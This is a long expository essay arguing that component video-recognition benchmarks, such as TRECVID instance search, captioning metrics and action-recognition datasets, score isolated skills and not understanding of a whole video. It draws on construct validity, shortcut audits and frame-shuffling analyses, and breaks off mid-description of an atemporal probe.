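# Why component benchmarks for video recognition do not measure understanding of a whole video

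## The claim that component scores do not measure understanding of a whole video

Video understanding is a field of artificial intelligence that aims to build software that can work out who appears in a video, what they do, where they are and, in the most ambitious version, what story the whole video tells. Researchers compare their systems using benchmarks, which are standard tests that any group can run. Many benchmarks use short clips and score one skill at a time, such as finding a given person, describing ten seconds of footage in a sentence, or picking the right activity from a list.

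Curtis, Awad and colleagues (2020), in *HLVU*, objected that what they called "component tasks" do not test holistic video understanding. A component task scores one recognition skill on short pieces of video, apart from the rest of the video. Holistic video understanding means grasping who is in a video, what their relationships are, what happens and why, across its whole length. The four researchers worked at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which itself runs some of these component tasks.

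### What a video benchmark consists of

A video benchmark has four parts: a collection of videos, a task, reference answers and a metric. In a captioning test, for instance, the videos may be clips from social media. The task is to write one sentence about each clip, the reference answers are sentences people wrote about the same clips, and the metric is a formula that scores how similar the system's sentences are to the reference answers. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a metric as a way to summarise a system's performance as a single score in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*.

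A benchmark score usually has to represent a broader ability than the task tests directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability the "phenomenon" and separates it from the task and the metric that together represent it. In its example, GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark for language models, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric counts exact matches with the right answer. The score directly measures performance on the word problems, so any conclusion about reasoning is an inference that needs its own support.

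Video can also be divided into units of different sizes, and component tasks use shots and clips. A shot is one uninterrupted camera take. Software can usually find the cuts between shots with a simple threshold rule, according to *Towards Long-Form Video Understanding* (Wu and Krähenbühl, 2021). A scene is a unit of story in one place and time, and it may contain many shots. *Development of a MultiModal Annotation Framework and Dataset for Deep Video Understanding* (Loc, Curtis and colleagues, 2022) reports that when NIST's annotators divided films into scenes, each ran for roughly 20 seconds to 2 minutes. A clip is any short excerpt, whether or not it starts or ends at a break in the story.

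The systems evaluated on these tests have changed a good deal since 2020. Many are now vision-language models, which take text together with images or video frames and answer in text. *Watch, Remember, Reason* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from short clips and isolated perception tasks to inputs that last minutes or hours. These changes make a component score easier to misread. A specialised search system could only return shots, so nobody would have asked it about the plot. But a vision-language model will produce some answer to any question, so a good captioning score looks more like a sign of general competence.

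### The argument from NIST

Curtis and colleagues write that video analysis detects and recognises particular visual concepts, such as people, objects, actions and events, usually "in isolation from the context of the video" and using visual clues alone. They give this as one reason why systems cannot connect the people in a video with its events and relationships. For example, they say the computer vision systems of 2020 could not work out the relationships between characters from a two-hour film.

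Curtis and colleagues then apply this criticism to three benchmarks. ActivityNet tests action recognition, in which a system assigns a clip or a stretch of video one or more labels from a fixed list of actions. It has 203 activity classes and 849 hours of video from online sharing sites, with an average of 1.41 activity instances per video. The other two benchmarks belong to TRECVID, NIST's evaluation campaign for video. In instance search, a system must find every shot that shows a particular person, place or object, or a given pairing such as a person doing an action. The footage comes from *EastEnders*, a BBC soap opera. In video-to-text captioning, a system writes one sentence about a video that typically lasts less than ten seconds. They call all three benchmarks "important efforts", but "component tasks and not targeting the real holistic problem".

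The *EastEnders* case is the clearest example. A soap opera is mostly about relationships, grudges and secrets, but a system can score perfectly on instance search without identifying any of them. It only needs to match a face and a place, or a face and an action, in each shot.

The argument is hard to dispute as a description of what the three tasks contain, but it is weaker as an explanation of why systems fell short. *HLVU* proposes a new test in which systems would answer questions drawn from a graph of a film's characters and relations. It reports no experiment in which a system with high component scores then failed to understand a film, and it does not show that testing skills separately held back the ability to understand a whole video.

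Wu and Krähenbühl, at the University of Texas at Austin, reached a similar diagnosis a year later and did run experiments. They wrote that the leading models of the time handled the "what", "who" and "where" of a video but struggled to connect them. They put this down partly to the tasks, many of which required little reasoning over time, and partly to the head start short-term models had from years of progress on still images. On their own benchmark of nine tasks, which included predicting the relationship between characters, existing short-term models did poorly against a model that tracked people and objects through the whole video. The videos typically ran for one to three minutes, which is much longer than the clips of under five seconds that most leading models processed, but far shorter than a film.

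### A promise in a film

*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from *Deadpool & Wolverine* (2024) to introduce a large set of questions about what film characters believe. Logan (Wolverine) comes from a ruined world. Thirty-five minutes in, Wade (Deadpool) assures him that the TVA, an agency that keeps order among the film's timelines, can repair it. At minute 61, Wade admits that he is not sure the agency can fix anything. At minute 112, Logan sees the agency decline to rewrite his past, and his trust in Wade turns out to have rested on a false belief.

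Suppose three systems perform the component tasks on this film without error. Instance search returns every shot of Wade and every shot of Logan. The captioner writes an accurate sentence for each shot, perhaps "two men in costume are talking", and the action recogniser labels the same shots "talking". None of this output would show that Wade misled Logan. A more accurate detector would not help, because recognising the deception requires connecting what Wade tells Logan at minute 35 with what he concedes at minute 61. Shaar and colleagues observe that no single scene contains both the belief and its correction. The deception is also largely in speech, which a purely visual system does not receive.

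Shaar and colleagues approximated richer recognition by giving models the screenplay, with its dialogue, names and stage directions, in place of the video. The models' answers were still far from complete, even though the questions and reference answers were based on the same screenplays. Some of the shortfall may come from the questions, which language models wrote. Two people checked a sample of 150 questions, and both wanted to keep 83.3% of them. Even so, the result suggests that correctly listing who was present and what they said is not enough to understand the story.

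### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because they also try to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or personality. They call the ability or trait that a test's users say it measures a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the test's scores reflect it.

Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test omits important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. A driving test that consisted only of parallel parking would have this fault, even if the examiners marked it fairly. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something besides that ability. One form of it, construct-irrelevant easiness, occurs when stray clues let people answer correctly without the ability, or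 when the material is familiar, as when someone taking a reading test already knows the passage.

Curtis and colleagues found underrepresentation in video benchmarks, though they did not use that word. If the construct is holistic video understanding, a captioning test covers only what can be shown in ten seconds and described in one sentence.

Researchers across AI often neglect this issue. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. This count was generous, since even an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want could qualify as evidence.

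### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that component benchmarks do not measure understanding can mean at least three things, and showing that one is true does not show that the others are.

The omission claim is that component tasks leave out parts of understanding, which one can check by reading the task. Instance search in *EastEnders*, for example, does not require a system to identify a motive or a lie. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as a matter of content validity, which is whether an evaluation covers the full scope of a construct or only a subset that is easy to measure. For the three benchmarks that Curtis and colleagues discuss, the omission claim is close to true by definition. Researchers still have to specify what is missing and find out whether the proposed replacements supply it.

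The shortcut claim is that systems can score well on a benchmark without the skill it is meant to test. Checking this requires removing the evidence that a system should need and seeing whether the score drops. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They gave models progressively more input: the answer options alone, then the question, then other items from the same benchmark, then a single frame or written captions, and finally the video with its frames shuffled or most of its length cut. They counted a benchmark as broken once a model with one of these reduced inputs came within five percentage points of a reference model's score with the ordinary video input. Thirty-five benchmarks broke before any model had seen a frame. On the 51 benchmarks where they tried both changes to the video, shuffling the frames preserved a median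 of 96% of the original accuracy. The order of events can change what a story means, as when a promise comes before or after the admission that it was empty, so a benchmark whose scores barely change when frames are shuffled is a doubtful measure of whether a system understands a story.

Some benchmarks in the audit broke partly because the reference model did little better than guessing, and 38 of the 115 survived every attack. The audit also covered only multiple-choice tests, so it left out instance search and captioning. Shortcuts are not limited to component tasks, either. Curtis and colleagues cite a finding that a model could answer about half the questions in MovieQA, a test of story comprehension, from the questions and answer options alone.

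The prediction claim is that component scores do not predict which systems will follow a story well. This claim could be false even though component benchmarks do not test whether a system can follow a story. A vocabulary test contains no argument to follow and no plot to remember, yet people who do well on it tend to be good readers. Component scores might be predictive in the same way, and only results from the same systems on both component and whole-video tests can show whether they are.

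Component scores may predict which model understands whole videos best, but they don't measure how well it understands them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. If that pattern extends to video, the model that is best at captioning may well be the best at following films too. But a ranking gives only an order, so the model at the top of both lists could still miss most of a plot if every other model missed more.

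### What component tasks are for

Defenders of component tasks can fairly answer much of this by saying that the tasks were designed to measure components. If a system gets the question about Wade and Logan wrong, it may have confused the two men, missed the dialogue, lost track of minute 35 by the time it reached minute 112, or had all the facts and failed to put them together. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, and separate tests are the obvious way to find out. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each sub-component of an ability separately.

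People also build larger systems from components. Wu and Krähenbühl criticised short-term models but built their own long-form model on existing detectors and trackers. *ActionAtlas* (2024), a benchmark of specialised actions in short videos, suggests that understanding short clips could serve as a foundation for understanding long videos, since a captioner can summarise a long video piece by piece and a language model can then reason over the summaries. This assumes that understanding the pieces can be combined into understanding the whole, which is a much stronger claim than that components are worth measuring. Shaar and colleagues offer a first piece of evidence against relying on captions in this way. On their film questions, models did worse with captions and subtitles than with the video itself.

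The more modest defence fits the theory of testing well. Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test itself, so a captioning benchmark can validly measure captioning without validly measuring story comprehension. Raji and colleagues argue the same about famous benchmarks such as ImageNet, which tests object recognition in still images. They object to presenting such tests as measures of general visual ability, but do not deny that the tests are useful.

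On this view, component tasks mislead only when someone reads them as measures of understanding. It is harder to establish how often that happens with video, and Curtis and colleagues quote nobody who took a captioning score as proof that a system had followed a film. The field's vocabulary does make this mistake easy. ActivityNet was introduced as a benchmark for "human activity understanding", but its tasks are naming an activity and marking where it starts and stops.

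## What instance search and video captioning score

TRECVID is an open evaluation that NIST runs every year. NIST publishes a collection of videos and a set of problems, research teams submit their systems' output, and NIST grades it. One system's complete set of answers is called a run. In both instance search and video-to-text captioning, a run's score is an average of many judgements, each about a few seconds of video.

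### Instance search

In its final year, instance search used 464 hours of *EastEnders* footage, or about 471,500 shots, according to *Evaluating Multiple Video Understanding and Retrieval Tasks at TRECVID 2021* (Awad, Butt and colleagues, 2022). *TRECVID 2021 Video Summarization Introduction and Task Overview* (Curtis and Jones) gives the average shot length as 3.5 seconds, so a two-minute conversation would span more than thirty shots.

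The instance search task grew harder in stages. From 2010 to 2015, systems looked for one object, person or place at a time. From 2016 to 2018, they looked for a given person in a given place, and from 2019 to 2021, they looked for a given person doing a given action.

A query in the final version contained the character's name and four still frames, with a mask marking the relevant part of each frame. It also included the name of the action, a short description, and four to six sample clips. The system returned up to 1,000 shots, ranked from most to least likely to show that character doing that action. Most runs were automatic, but in the rest a person could spend up to five minutes per query filtering or reordering the results.

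All three teams that finished in 2021 scored each shot separately for the person and the action, then merged the results. Wuhan University's system, for example, compared faces in the footage with those in the example frames, and used separate models to detect characteristic movements and people interacting with objects. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *WHU-NERCMS at TRECVID2018*, had handled the person-in-place queries the same way, with one search for the place and another for the person.

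For each query, NIST then pooled the top-ranked shots from all the runs and removed duplicates. A human assessor played the shots and decided whether the character was visibly doing the action in each one. The assessor started with the shots that systems had ranked highest and worked down until relevant shots became rare or time ran out. In 2021 the assessors judged 76,305 shots and accepted 8,508. Each judgment was a yes or no about a single shot, so a character phoning for a taxi and the same character phoning a blackmailer would both count as "holding a phone".

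### Average precision

Average precision turns these verdicts into a number. For each relevant shot in the ranked list, we calculate the fraction of shots up to and including that shot that are relevant. Average precision is the sum of these fractions divided by the total number of relevant shots.

Suppose three shots in the collection show the character holding a phone, and a system ranks them first, third and fourth. At rank 1, one shot out of one is relevant. At rank 3 it is two out of three, and at rank 4 three out of four:

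average precision = (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.81

The system would have scored 1 if it had put all three relevant shots at the top, and 0.002 if it had put them at ranks 998, 999 and 1,000. Missing a relevant shot also lowers the score. If there had been a fourth that the system never returned, the sum would have stayed the same but the divisor would have been 4, giving a score of 0.60. A run's overall result is its mean average precision, the mean of these scores over all queries.

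In 2021 Wuhan University's team had the highest mean average precision both with and without human help. Awad and colleagues report that all three teams improved on their earlier results. But scores varied widely by query, mostly because of the action involved. The median automatic run scored 0.674 on one query and 0.057 on another. Holding a phone and sitting on a couch were the easiest actions to find, while carrying a bag and opening a door to enter were the hardest. Both the best and the average scores were lower than on the older person-in-place queries.

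When Curtis and colleagues criticised instance search in 2020, systems were still some way from mastering it, and poor recognition was a plausible reason that those systems could not follow a story.

NIST ended the task after 2021 and replaced it with Deep Video Understanding, a task on whole films. NIST still tests shot search through ad-hoc video search, which Awad's *TREC 2025 Ad-hoc Video Search (AVS) Track Overview* describes as a long-running benchmark. Each query in that benchmark is a line of free text, such as "a man wearing a checked shirt".

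Systems have improved quickly at this, though assessors still judge one shot at a time. The best fully automatic run scored 0.292 in 2023 (Awad, Curtis and colleagues, *TRECVID 2023*, 2024) and 0.425 in 2024 (Awad, Fiscus and colleagues, *TRECVID 2024*, 2025). These scores estimate average precision from a sample of judged shots. The queries differed between the two years, but on a fixed set of ten, a team from Japan's National Institute of Informatics and Vietnam's University of Information Technology also improved from 0.161 to 0.482 in one year.

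### Video-to-text

In the captioning task, which began in 2016, systems write one sentence about each clip. The clips lasted 3 to 10 seconds until 2023 and up to 15 seconds in 2024. The 2024 instructions require systems to write each sentence "independently from any previously generated sentences".

NIST's annotators write the reference captions. In 2021 five people described each clip, and NIST asked them to cover four things where they could: who is in the video, what they are doing, where it is and when. It didn't ask them to explain why the events happen. NIST had also removed clips made up of several unrelated segments, because even people find those hard to describe. The test therefore consists of short moments that a person can describe in a sentence. Even so, people described them quite differently. One annotator averaged 17 words per caption and another averaged 32.

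Software then compares each system's caption with the references, using several metrics:

- BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures what share of the words and short word sequences in the caption also appear in a reference.
- METEOR also checks how much of the reference the caption covers, and it accepts synonyms and different forms of a word.
- CIDEr gives more weight to rare wording, so matching "trombone" earns more than matching "a man".
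- SPICE turns both sentences into small graphs of objects, attributes and relations, and compares the graphs.

NIST also used a human check called direct assessment. Crowd workers watched a clip, read one caption and rated from 0 to 100 how well it described the clip. To catch careless raters, the organisers added captions they had spoiled, for example by replacing the man in "A man and a woman are dancing on a table" with a horse. They gave less weight to raters who failed to mark these captions down.

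In 2021 no system matched the human captions on direct assessment, in which people rate the captions. Scores on the automatic metrics correlated closely with these ratings across the teams' main runs, at 0.91 for METEOR and 0.99 for BLEU and CIDEr. There were only five such runs, so this is weak evidence.

The metrics agreed much less about individual captions. Leaving aside two versions of CIDEr, correlations between metrics ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, so they can't all reliably indicate whether a particular caption is right. Averaging over 1,677 clips hides this because errors on single captions partly cancel out.

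The table shows the best results from 2024 and the results of one team from Renmin University of China that entered every year from 2021 and captioned the same 300 clips each time. Both sets of results come from Awad and colleagues.

| Metric | Best score of any team, 2024 | Renmin team on fixed clips, 2021 | Renmin team on fixed clips, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.183 | 0.042 | 0.144 |
| METEOR | 0.386 | 0.335 | 0.418 |
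| CIDEr | 0.875 | 0.651 | 0.933 |
| SPICE | 0.181 | 0.128 | 0.195 |

The improvement is real but hard to interpret. A BLEU score of 0.183 does not mean 18% of the captions were correct, and CIDEr can go above 1. The 2024 results also cover only the automatic metrics, so they don't show how close the systems came to human captions.

Captioning scores also depend on style. The University of Augsburg's 2021 team trained its captioner directly to raise its CIDEr and BLEU scores, which rewards writing like the references. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) entered general vision-language models and report in *PolySmart @ TRECVid 2024 Video-To-Text* that fine-tuning them on the task's own captions helped substantially. Their best CIDEr score was still only 0.038, and the scores alone don't show whether their captions were wrong or just worded differently from the references.

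Most systems also ignored the soundtrack. In 2024, 21 of the 29 runs used only visual features. Ignoring sound loses little information when a clip shows a dog on a beach, but a great deal when it comes from a drama.

### A caption with the roles reversed

If the reference caption is "a man hands a woman a letter" and the system writes "a woman hands a man a letter", the system has reversed the giver and the recipient.

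Both sentences have seven words, and they are the same seven words. Every word in the system's caption appears in the reference, so its unigram precision, the share of single words that match, is 7/7 = 1. The caption has six bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words:

- "a woman", "hands a", "a man" and "a letter" also occur in the reference.
- "woman hands" and "man a" do not.

Bigram precision is therefore 4/6, or 0.67.

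Suppose another system writes the correct caption "a woman gets a letter from a man". Six of its eight words match, for a unigram precision of 0.75, and three of its seven bigrams match, for a bigram precision of 0.43. The correct caption scores lower than the false one on both measures.

BLEU normally counts sequences of up to four words, which changes the result but doesn't help much. Neither caption shares any three-word sequence with the reference, so both would get zero unless the software applied some smoothing. Awad and colleagues say that BLEU performs poorly on individual sentences and that they expect less of it here. METEOR gives full credit for the matching words but deducts for their scrambled order.

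SPICE does better because its graphs record who does what, but it also gives credit for naming the things in the scene. If it extracts a man, a woman, a letter and one relation (the man hands over the letter), the false caption still matches three of the four items.

A person doing direct assessment would see the mistake at once, so the role reversal is a weakness of automatic grading that better grading can fix. Role reversals matter for stories, which often depend on who betrayed whom. They also matter when people give captions to a language model to answer questions about a film, because the model cannot detect from the captions that the letter went in the other direction.

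### Why shuffling the shots leaves the score unchanged

Perfect grading would still leave a deeper limit, which both tasks share. Imagine a film with N shots and a system that writes a caption for each. If m is the grade for one caption, whether it comes from a formula or a person, then the run's score is

score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

Putting a film's shots in random order doesn't change the captioning score. Each shot still shows the same thing, so its correct caption and the grade for the system's caption stay the same. The score is the sum of these grades, so their order doesn't matter.

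Instance search scores also don't depend on when shots appear in the episode. Average precision depends on which shots are relevant and where the system ranked them, and the system ranks them by confidence. A shot of a character holding a phone is just as relevant before a funeral scene as after it.

But shuffling the shots changes the story. In *Deadpool & Wolverine*, Wade makes Logan a promise and later admits he couldn't be sure of keeping it. If the admission came first, he would seem either to have overcome his doubts before promising or to have lied despite admitting them. The faces, places and actions in each shot would be the same. If a score is the same for the real film and the shuffled one, it can't be measuring whether a system can distinguish the two stories.

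The argument assumes that the system gives the same output for each shot after the shuffle, but some systems would not. Wuhan University's 2021 entry adjusted each shot's score using the scores of neighbouring shots, because an action such as a phone call often continues across a cut. This adjustment would stop working on shuffled footage, and the entry might do worse. But the entry used the neighbouring scores only to estimate whether an action was still happening in a given shot.

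In instance search and video-to-text, an assessor needs to see only one shot or clip to grade each item. This, rather than averaging, is why the scores don't measure understanding of a whole video. An exam on a novel also averages marks across questions, regardless of their order, but it can test understanding of the whole book because a question like "Why does she leave him?" depends on several chapters in the right order.

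The order of frames matters within a clip. If footage of a woman picking up a letter runs backwards, she puts it down instead, so the correct caption changes. Captioning therefore tests some understanding of time, but only up to 10 or 15 seconds.

The systems may still have some grasp of stories, but a system that could follow the plot of *EastEnders* perfectly would get no credit for that ability in either task. This follows from how the tasks are scored, whereas Song and colleagues had to run models to find out how shuffling affected multiple-choice benchmarks.

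### How caption grading changed in 2025 and 2026

Word-overlap metrics suited captions of about a dozen words describing a few seconds of video. Vision-language models can now write whole paragraphs, and many newer benchmarks use a language model to score them. In the simplest version, the model compares the whole caption with a reference and outputs a score.

This makes the score depend heavily on the judge. *OmniCapBench* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team and two universities, tested this by giving the same captions to three judges. The weakest judge gave them an average of 71, the middle one 83 and the strongest 94, so a developer could gain 23 points just by changing the judge. Scores varied less, from 53 to 61, when the judges instead used the captions to answer specific questions about the video. However, these questions check only the details that someone thought to ask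 about.

The alternative in *OmniCapBench* is to grade a description element by element. The system doesn't write a paragraph. It fills in a structured record with three parts:

- a list of the people, objects and places in the video, each with its own identifier
- a list of sounds and lines of dialogue, with start and end times
- a list of shots, with links to the people and sounds in each one

Ordinary code then checks the record for errors such as undefined identifiers or a sound linked to a shot at a different time. The next step is to pair the record's entries with those in a reference record, mostly by how well their times overlap. A language model only has to compare short matched entries, such as two descriptions of the same man's clothes. It compares them in both directions to catch details that the system left out or made up. One model, for instance, described a man with a leaf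 blower as wearing protective eyewear that wasn't in the video. With this method, the three judges' scores all fell between 56.8 and 58.3.

That is a clear gain in reliability, though judges can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. The paper checks the scores against people once, using 200 videos on which older metrics rated a stronger and a weaker model about equally. Human reviewers preferred the stronger model by 74.2% to 25.8%, and the element-by-element scores also favoured it. This shows that the older metrics can miss real differences, but not how often they do, because the researchers picked videos where the metrics had tied.

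A low score can reflect trouble with the structured format as well as with the video. The researchers left specialised captioning models out of the main comparison because those models were bad at producing the records. Seed2.0, a ByteDance model, scored under 5% on sound events because it listed hardly any.

Other recent benchmarks are also using longer clips and including sound. *AVSCap* (2026) has 1,226 clips of 30 to 120 seconds, each with speech, sound effects and music. Its annotators had to describe each sound next to the event it belongs to.

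### Whether the new grading reaches beyond the clip

Unlike TRECVID captioning, *OmniCapBench* tests whether a system can keep track of identities across shots, for example by recognising that the woman in shot 2 is the same woman as in shot 9. It scores this separately. Its videos run for up to five minutes, though most are under one, and they average about 15 shots. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.7% on identifying the people and objects in a video but only 37.8% on keeping their identities consistent across cuts, which was the best result of any model. The open-weight models all scored below 12%.

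Following any story requires recognizing the same person across shots, since a viewer has to be able to tell that the man who made a promise is the man who broke it. This is also a connection between shots, which neither TRECVID task scores. But the shuffling argument still applies, because the woman in shot 2 is still the woman in shot 9 if the shots change places. If someone shuffled the video and updated the times in the reference record to match, a system could earn the same identity score for a story that no longer made sense. The record has no entries for motives, relationships or lies. It includes dialogue, so Wade's assurance and his admission could both appear in it word for word, but no part of the score depends on noticing that they conflict.

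In 2025, NIST tried a different approach, a pilot in which systems answer questions about videos. *Video Question Answering (VQA) 2025 Track* (Awad, Purushotham and Godil, 2025) describes a test of 2,000 YouTube Shorts of about 30 seconds each, with one question per video. Some questions are about causes, motives or the point of the whole video, such as why a woman started running. The captioning instructions left out questions of this kind. For some of them the order of events matters, so shuffling the shots could easily change the answer.

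The top three systems reached about 75% on the multiple-choice version, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. When systems had to write their own answers, NIST graded the answers mainly with text-similarity metrics, including METEOR, and average METEOR scores were only 0.20 to 0.30. These metrics still have the role-reversal problem, because an answer in which the girl pranked her father shares nearly all its words with one in which he pranked her.

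The pilot tests whether a system understands a whole video, but only a very short one. Thirty seconds is long enough for a prank and the reaction to it, but Logan's misplaced trust in Wade takes 77 minutes to play out. Neither the pilot nor *OmniCapBench* requires a system to keep track of anything for that long.

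## What action recognition scores

The main versions of action recognition differ in how much footage the system has to search before it chooses a label.

### Naming, timing and detecting actions

Kinetics tests action recognition in its simplest form. *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017) describes it as a collection of 400 kinds of human action with more than 400 clips of each, every clip from a different YouTube video. The clips last about ten seconds and are already trimmed to the action. The system gives each clip a label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of clips for which the system's first choice is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its five best guesses. Random guessing would have a top-1 accuracy of 0.25%.

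*ActivityNet Challenge 2017 Summary* (2017) reports that a single model from the winning team reached 76.3% top-1 and 92.9% top-5 accuracy on Kinetics, and that the team's combined models scored higher. By comparison, *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) reports 88.6% top-1 accuracy for a model called VANE. Its developers froze the encoder, the part of the model that turns video into numbers, and trained only a small classifier on the encoder's output.

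ActivityNet uses untrimmed videos, with an average of 137 for each activity according to Curtis and colleagues. Crowdworkers marked where the activity starts and stops. If a system only has to name the activity, the usual metric is again top-1 accuracy. If it also has to find the start and end, researchers use mean average precision, as in *InternVideo* (2022). Mean average precision works the same way here as in instance search, except that the system ranks stretches of time instead of shots.

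It also needs a rule for when a stretch is close enough to count. The rule divides the time that the predicted and real stretches share by the total time they cover. Suppose someone plays the violin from second 20 to second 40, and the system answers 25 to 45. The two stretches share 15 seconds and together cover 25:

overlap = 15 / 25 = 0.6

This answer counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. ActivityNet averages results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a system needs accurate timing to score well.

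The third version is activity detection in surveillance footage, which TRECVID runs as Activities in Extended Video (ActEV). The 2022 test covered 20 activities in 16 hours of video (Awad, Curtis and colleagues, 2023, *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022*). In the staged footage, more than 100 actors performed scripted and unscripted activities on camera at a training centre, some with objects or vehicles. Surveillance video can run for a long time without any listed activity, so a system that raised constant alarms would miss nothing but be useless. ActEV therefore measures how many real activities a system misses while keeping false alarms below a set level, and a lower score is better.

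### What a label leaves out

Suppose two films each show a woman hugging her brother. In one, he has just come home from prison. In the other, she has just told the police where to find him. A system that labels both clips "hugging" and gives the exact second when each hug begins and ends would get full marks for both.

An action label such as "hug" omits who is acting, towards whom, why, and what happens as a result. A richer set of labels could record the parts that are visible in the clip, such as that a woman started the hug or that her brother didn't return it. But the reason for the hug is usually elsewhere in the film, so no label based on ten seconds of footage could reliably include it.

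Using film clips doesn't solve this problem. AVA labels 80 basic physical actions in 430 fifteen-minute film clips. Unlike Kinetics, it attaches each label to a particular person at a particular moment, but the labels describe what that person's body is doing, not which character it is. *MovieNet* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) argues that labels such as "stand" and "sit" dominate AVA, and that actions like standing, talking and watching reveal little about a story. The film dataset it introduces leaves out such tags.

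The first part of the complaint is easier to address, because AVA's usual metric averages over the action classes and so gives "stand" no more weight than a rare action. The second part is harder, because film characters do spend most of their time standing, sitting and talking, and an accurate record of their physical actions will mostly consist of those words. The labels are reasonable for testing the recognition of basic actions, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge was AVA's purpose. More eventful tags would make a better index of a film, but "hugging" is fairly eventful and still doesn't distinguish the two stories.

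### Hiding the person

People tend to ski on snow and dive into pools, so a system can often label an action correctly by recognising the place. Its score therefore may not reflect how well it recognises actions.

He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016), in *Human Action Recognition without Human*, tested how well a network recognizes actions when the person is hidden. They used *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012), a collection of 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 action classes. They took a network trained on ordinary clips and covered the middle of every frame, where the person usually is, with a black block. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 47.4%, still far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing. When they reversed the mask to show only the middle of the frame, accuracy was 56.9%. The network was therefore only 9.5 points more accurate with most of the background hidden than with most of the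 person hidden.

The researchers counted 1,114 of 3,783 test clips in which the mask hid the person only partly. They also didn't retrain the network on frames with black areas, which may have lowered both results. Even so, 47.4% is slightly higher than the 44.5% that Soomro and colleagues reported in 2012 for a method that used the whole picture, although they divided the clips differently for testing.

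### A dataset built around motion

Something-Something is an attempt to remove these clues. In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) observed that a single image was often enough to predict the label in existing datasets. Those datasets were mostly made by labelling videos found online, whereas Goyal and colleagues started with the labels and asked crowdworkers to film videos to match them.

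Each label was a template such as "Dropping [something] into [something]". A worker picked a template, acted it out with any suitable objects, uploaded the video and named the objects. The 1,133 workers made 108,499 clips for 174 templates, averaging four seconds each. They used at least a few thousand different objects, so recognising a shoe or a cup doesn't reveal the action.

The researchers also grouped similar-looking templates and encouraged workers to film every template in a group with the same object. One group has three pokes: one so light that the object barely moves, one that moves it slightly, and one that knocks it over. Other groups pair a real action with a pretended one, such as putting something behind an object and only pretending to leave it there. The hand moves in much the same way in both, so a system has to check where the object ends up.

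Standard networks did badly at first, and the first baseline on all 174 templates classified only 11.5% of clips correctly. VANE now scores 75.9% on a larger second version of the dataset.

### Running the clips backwards

*Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of dataset by training two networks on clips in the normal order, then testing each on normal and reversed clips. One network, I3D, has filters that span several frames, so it can detect change over time. The other, I2D, replaces these with single-frame filters. The table shows top-1 accuracy.

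| Test clips | I3D | I2D |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, played forwards | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| Kinetics, played backwards | 71.1% | 67.2% |
| Something-Something, played forwards | 45.8% | 34.4% |
| Something-Something, played backwards | 15.2% | 35.2% |

On Kinetics, reversing the clips made no difference to I3D's score, so the direction of time, which any account of cause and effect depends on, contributed nothing to it. Motion could still have helped, because juggling looks much the same in either direction, and I3D beat I2D by four points.

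I3D's score on Something-Something falls to 15.2% when the clips are played backwards. A clip of a cup moving from left to right then shows it moving from right to left, and the templates include both motions. A system that understood the reversed clip perfectly would give the opposite label and be marked wrong. The fall is therefore a sign that I3D was using the direction of motion, not simply that the reversed clips confused it.

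I2D, a network that cannot use the order of frames, still got about a third of the Something-Something labels right, when guessing would give less than 1%. Some actions can be recognised from a single moment. A half-torn sheet of paper in someone's hands, for example, suggests tearing. The dataset's design made motion much more useful for recognising actions, but not necessary for every clip.

Researchers still find that Something-Something depends more on change over time than Kinetics does. *PKS⁴* (2026) describes a model designed to track such change, which reached 74.3% on the second version of Something-Something and beat the strongest rivals there. Its advantage was smaller on Kinetics, and the paper links this to that dataset's weaker reliance on fine detail over time. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* lists Kinetics under "appearance understanding", together with the still-image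 test ImageNet, and Something-Something under "motion understanding". *V-JEPA 2* (2025) also treats appearance and motion as separate abilities and uses Something-Something to test motion.

### Choosing one good frame

By 2022 researchers were also testing video models with plain-language questions and search queries, which seem to require more than picking a label from a list. Two papers that year checked whether the models needed more than one frame.

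Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, built what they call an atemporal probe. It works in four steps:

1. It takes a handful of frames from the video, without any record of their order.
2. CLIP, a model trained to match still images with text, turns each frame into numbers. The researchers keep CLIP frozen, so it never learns anything from the videos.
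3. A small network chooses one frame, using the question as a guide where there is one.
4. Only that frame's numbers go forward, and the answer that matches them best wins.

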